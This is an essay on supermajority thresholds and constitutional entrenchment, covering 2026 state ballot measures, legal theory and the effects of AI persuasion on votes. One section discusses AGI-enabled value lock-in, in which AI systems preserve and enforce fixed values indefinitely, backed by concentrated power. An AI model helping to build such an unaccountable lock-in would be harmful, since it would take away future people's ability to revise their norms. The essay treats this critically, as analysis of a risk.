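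North Dakotans voted against their measure 123,715 to 96,433, according to the unofficial count in Minot Daily News' *Constitutional measures headed for defeat* (2026). In South Dakota, fifteen counties voted for the 60 percent threshold, but they cast less than 7 percent of the state's votes, according to Dakota Free Press' *Republicans Get More Backing for Amendment L/60% Threshold in Smaller Counties* (2026), a blog post by an opponent of the measure.

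The arguments were much the same as those among political theorists. In North Dakota, Bismarck Source's *ND Ballot Measure 1 Debate* (2026) quotes Amy Jacobson, who leads an advocacy group opposed to the measure, warning that a minority could overrule the majority. Supporters called the rule a safeguard for the state's constitution and cited past amendments that had won more than 60 percent as evidence that good proposals could still pass. That evidence is weaker than it sounds because it leaves out the good proposals that won a smaller share.

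Utah had the most direct argument about persuasion. *Controversial Utah constitutional amendment losing big across the state* (Gehrke, 2026) reports that the sponsor, Senator Lincoln Fillmore, wanted to protect families from out-of-state groups that spend heavily on measures to raise their taxes. In early September, half of voters supported the 60 percent rule and 21 percent opposed it. The Fairness Project, a group based in Washington, D.C., then supplied most of the opposition's money, about $1.7 million, while two groups on the other side together spent about $120,000. By late October, 34 percent supported the rule and 56 percent opposed it.

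Among people with an opinion, support had fallen from about 70 percent to 38 percent in under two months. Fillmore could reasonably say that outside money had done what he feared. Opponents could reply that many people knew little about the measure in September and changed their minds once they learned what it would do. They could also point out that two of Utah's best-known initiatives, which expanded Medicaid and legalised medical marijuana, won barely more than half the vote and would have needed 60 percent under the rule. The polls fit both accounts, but they show that support for a threshold can change as quickly as support for any other proposal, and that a vote in September might have produced a rule that most voters opposed by November.

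Missouri voters raised a threshold for their legislators when they passed Amendment 6 by a decisive margin, according to Kohler (2026) in *Missouri Voters Just Made It Much Harder for Lawmakers*. Legislators now need 80 percent support in both chambers to propose changing or repealing a law or amendment that citizens passed by initiative. If all 34 state senators vote, seven can stop such a proposal. Any change that gets through must then go back to the voters, according to Kellogg (2026) in *Missouri passes Amendment 6*.

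Supporters of Amendment 6 could cite Republican lawmakers' resistance to a Medicaid expansion that voters approved, their repeal of paid sick leave, and their attempt to reverse the abortion rights that voters added to the constitution in 2024. The legislature's own proposal, which would have required citizens' amendments to win every congressional district, had failed in August. Those amendments therefore still need only a simple majority (Kellogg, 2026, *Missouri voters reject Amendment 4*).

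Missouri's abortion amendment won 51.6 percent of the vote in 2024 and now has an 80 percent barrier against repeal by legislators. Citizens can still repeal an initiative by passing another one with a simple majority, though collecting the signatures takes time and money. To a critic of persuasion, easy passage followed by difficult legislative repeal looks like the worst combination, since one good campaign can win a protection that few later legislatures could repeal. But Amendment 6 mostly moves the power to reconsider from legislators to voters, whereas Florida's rule reduces it for everyone.

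### Whether one majority may bind the next

By tradition, a legislature can't stop a later one from repealing its laws. Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule criticized this tradition in *Legislative Entrenchment: A Reappraisal* (2002). They argued that legislatures already bind their successors by borrowing money, signing treaties and building things that are expensive to tear down, and that a law requiring a supermajority for its own repeal is a similar tool. In their view, such a law can make a government's promises more credible and is no easier to misuse than a legislature's other powers.

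John Roberts and Erwin Chemerinsky replied in 2003 that entrenchment would let a temporary majority keep governing after voters had replaced it. Entrenched moral norms also differ from debts. A later government that inherits a debt has less money but still decides how to use the rest, while one that inherits an entrenched abortion law, whether permissive or restrictive, can't decide the question.

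McGinnis and Rappaport took a middle position the same year in *Symmetric Entrenchment*. They would let a supermajority rule protect a law against repeal only if the law needed the same supermajority to pass. A 56 percent majority then couldn't require 60 percent from its opponents. This removes the advantage that Florida's 2006 majority gave itself, but opponents who come of age later still have to meet a threshold they never agreed to.

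Defenders of binding rules often compare adopting a constitution to Ulysses having his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The comparison, made famous by the philosopher Jon Elster, fits the worry about persuasion well because Ulysses knew in advance that the song would make him want something he would regret. The political theorist Stephen Holmes added that some limits make self-government possible. Regularly scheduled elections and free speech restrict what the current majority may do, but without them a later one couldn't form or make itself heard.

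Elster later withdrew much of the comparison, accepting in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) that people who write constitutions usually bind others, not themselves. Jeremy Waldron objects that a society that changes its mind isn't like a sailor under a spell. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999) he imagines a woman named Bridget who, after long wavering about religion, settles on faith in a personal God. She locks up her theological books and gives a friend the key, telling the friend never to return it, even if she asks. If the friend refuses when she later has doubts and asks for it, the friend is siding with one of Bridget's considered opinions against another, not saving her from weakness of will.

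Waldron's objection is strong against entrenching one answer to a moral dispute, such as whether abortion should be legal. It is weaker against the limits Holmes has in mind, such as protections for free speech and regular elections, because these let a society reconsider its views, as the key would let Bridget reconsider hers.

The comparison with Ulysses also depends on timing, because he had himself bound to the mast before he heard the Sirens. Voters who entrench a norm at the height of a successful campaign have already been exposed to the persuasion, and may be binding themselves to the persuader's choice. A precommitment against persuasion should therefore be made before the campaign, and should govern the decision procedure rather than the outcome.

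### Smaller steps

According to Gilbert, in *Entrenchment, Incrementalism, and Constitutional Collapse*, entrenchment through high thresholds also confines change to small steps. In his example, a tax rate stands at 1 percent, and three legislators would prefer 2, 10 and 20 percent. By majority vote they can raise it to 10, because two of them prefer that to 1. If they must be unanimous, they can make only a small change, such as a rise to 2 percent, because the first legislator would rather keep 1 than accept 10.

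The same applies to moral norms that come in degrees. Suppose abortion is legal up to 6 weeks, and three voters would prefer limits of 8, 15 and 24 weeks. A majority can move the limit to 15. Under unanimity, it has to stay below 10, because the voter who prefers 8 would rather keep 6 than go above 10.

Small steps limit how far a brilliant campaign can move an entrenched norm at once, but they also make it harder to correct a norm that one has already established. Gilbert shows that if opinion keeps moving in one direction, an entrenched law may change again and again without catching up. If the three legislators come to prefer 3, 11 and 21 percent, they can raise the rate from 2 to 3 percent, but two of them remain as dissatisfied as before, so the law is neither stable nor popular. Gilbert concludes that special interests have more to gain from entrenchment than people realise.

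The effect is weaker when opinion changes sharply or when the question is yes or no. Americans repealed Prohibition in a single step because by 1933 enough states wanted it gone to ratify the repeal amendment.

A fixed threshold can also become harder to meet without anyone voting to raise it. In *Amending the Constitution*, Dixon and Holden (2009) argue that this has happened in the United States as Congress and the number of states have grown. The share of members voting yes tends to stray less from its average in a large group than in a small one. If each state had an independent 60 percent chance of ratifying an amendment, the chance that at least three quarters would ratify it would be about 17 percent with 13 states and about 1 percent with 50.

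Formal rules may matter less than they do in these models. *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014) compares countries and finds that a nation's amendment culture, measured by how often it amended its constitution in the past, predicts constitutional change better than the amendment rule does. A country used to frequent amendment may get the votes it needs even under a demanding rule, and a country without that habit may leave an easy procedure unused.

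### Change by other routes

When people can't amend a constitution, they often try to change what it means. Bloom and Tebbe argue that Americans have always changed theirs through social movements, elections, ordinary laws and court rulings as well as formal amendments. McGinnis and Rappaport want to allow only formal amendments. Bloom and Tebbe reply that such a shift would itself be a major constitutional change, so by McGinnis and Rappaport's own standard it should need a supermajority. McGinnis and Rappaport have instead promoted it through books and articles.

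The case for using a threshold as a filter is weaker because change can come by other routes. A campaign that can't win two thirds of Congress and three quarters of the states can try to win five of the nine Supreme Court justices, or help elect the president and senators who choose them. The court made same-sex marriage a national right in 2015 by five votes to four. In 2022 five justices voted to end the constitutional right to abortion. A simple majority of senators had removed the 60-vote requirement for advancing Supreme Court nominees in 2017, which allowed the Senate to confirm three of those five with fewer than 60 votes each.

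Few people can take part in a judicial decision, but judges hear both sides and have to publish their reasons, so a frightening advertisement is less likely to sway them than to sway a distracted voter. However, five judges can change a constitutional norm, and reversing their decision by amendment takes the full supermajority. A high threshold for amendments therefore gives the most protection to whatever a bare majority of judges last decided.

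### Norms that AI could preserve

So far, entrenched norms have lasted only a limited time, because judges reinterpret them, officials stop enforcing them, and the people who cared about them die. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, could remove these limits.

The argument has three steps. First, error-corrected digital copies could preserve a detailed set of values without loss, and AI systems could judge how those values apply to situations that the people who wrote them never imagined. Second, AI systems could do all the work of an institution devoted to those values. If some systems began to drift from the values, the institution could restart one in its original state and consult it, or follow the majority view of many systems. In the extreme, the institution could forbid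 any line of thought that might change its values. Third, if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could last for millions of years.

These claims are about feasibility rather than likelihood. They assume developers will learn to give AI systems the values they intend, which nobody can yet do reliably. The third step also requires an extraordinary concentration of power. Less complete versions would still matter. A state that used AI to interpret and enforce an entrenched norm exactly as its drafters intended would close off the informal routes through which people now escape outdated rules.

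That would make entrenchment after a persuasive campaign far more dangerous. In the British experiments, most of the effect of a conversation with an AI faded within five to ten months. A norm could win a vote while the effect was fresh and remain in force long after almost everyone had returned to their old opinion. Under the error-cost formula, if wrongful adoption and wrongful rejection do equal harm per year, but a wrongful adoption would last 10,000 years and a wrongful rejection 10, the society should be more than 99.9 percent sure before it adopts the norm. Raising the threshold for adoption wouldn't solve the problem, because voters who share the same sources can't supply that much certainty even by voting unanimously. It is safer to leave the norm open to repeal.

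*AGI and Lock-in* also notes that liberal democracy may need some stability to survive. AI could, for example, preserve the value that people should make future decisions democratically. This resembles Holmes's defence of constitutional limits, since it protects later people's ability to choose without choosing for them. But even a procedure can lock in an advantage. A permanent 60 percent rule would favour whichever norms were in force when it began.

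The question already arises on a small scale, because some developers write "constitutions", documents that set out the values they want an AI model to follow. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that such documents mark each provision as settled, contested or deliberately left open. For a contested provision, the document would record the minority's wording alongside the main one. Otherwise nobody could later check whether an interest group had captured the process. A record of dissent gives no one the power to revise the text, but later readers can see from it what the real alternative was.

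### A high bar for adoption, for repeal, or for both

A society can set separate thresholds for adopting a norm and for repealing it. The table compares four combinations under the same changes in opinion. The first row is the campaign described earlier, in which support starts at 48 percent and half of voters have AI conversations just before the vote. Support among those voters rises to about 68 percent and later falls to 51, while support among the other half stays at 48. Total support is therefore 58 percent at the vote and 49.5 percent later. We assume that opponents call for repeal as soon as they have the votes, and that supporters try again if they lose.

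| Support for the new norm | Simple majority for both | 60 percent to adopt only | 60 percent for both | 60 percent to repeal only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58 at the vote, 49.5 within a year | Adopted, then repealed | Never adopted | Never adopted | Adopted and stays |
| 62 at the vote, 45 ten years later | Adopted, then repealed | Adopted, then repealed | Adopted and stays | Adopted and stays |
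| 56 throughout | Adopted and stays | Never adopted | Never adopted | Adopted and stays |
| 62 at the vote, 49 during a campaign against it, then 58 | Repealed, then restored | Repealed for good | Adopted and stays | Adopted and stays |

Requiring a supermajority only to repeal a norm is the worst choice for anyone who fears persuasion, because a persuader can entrench the norm by winning a simple majority once. Florida's voters adopted their supermajority threshold by simple majority, and Sweden's parliament passed its recent amendments before its two-thirds rule takes effect, so repealing either will require a supermajority.

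Raising both thresholds to the same level, as McGinnis and Rappaport recommend, stops the campaign in the first row and protects an adopted norm from a short campaign against it. The drawback appears in the second row, where 55 percent of voters reject a norm they can't repeal. Voters who adopted the norm because of a misleading campaign could later discover this and still lack the votes to repeal it.

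Requiring a supermajority only for adoption avoids that problem, since a majority can always repeal the new norm. It is the better rule if the main danger is that persuaders will win harmful changes. But it favors the old norm even after the country has abandoned it, as the last row shows. Persuaders can restore the old norm with a single majority vote, and its opponents then need 60 percent to replace it again. This version also fails the test adapted from Bostrom and Ord, because it requires less support to restore the old norm than to replace it. Supporters of this rule would need a reason to think the old norm itself was safer, such as that its effects are easier to undo.

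A society can also wait before making a norm hard to repeal. France legalized abortion by ordinary law in 1974 and put it in the constitution only in 2024. Until then, a simple majority in parliament could have repealed the law, so anyone who wanted to entrench it in 1974 would have had to keep the country persuaded for fifty years. By 2024 most voters had never lived under the old law, and the amendment passed overwhelmingly. Support that broad made repeal unlikely even without the amendment, so entrenchment added the least protection when it was easiest to justify.
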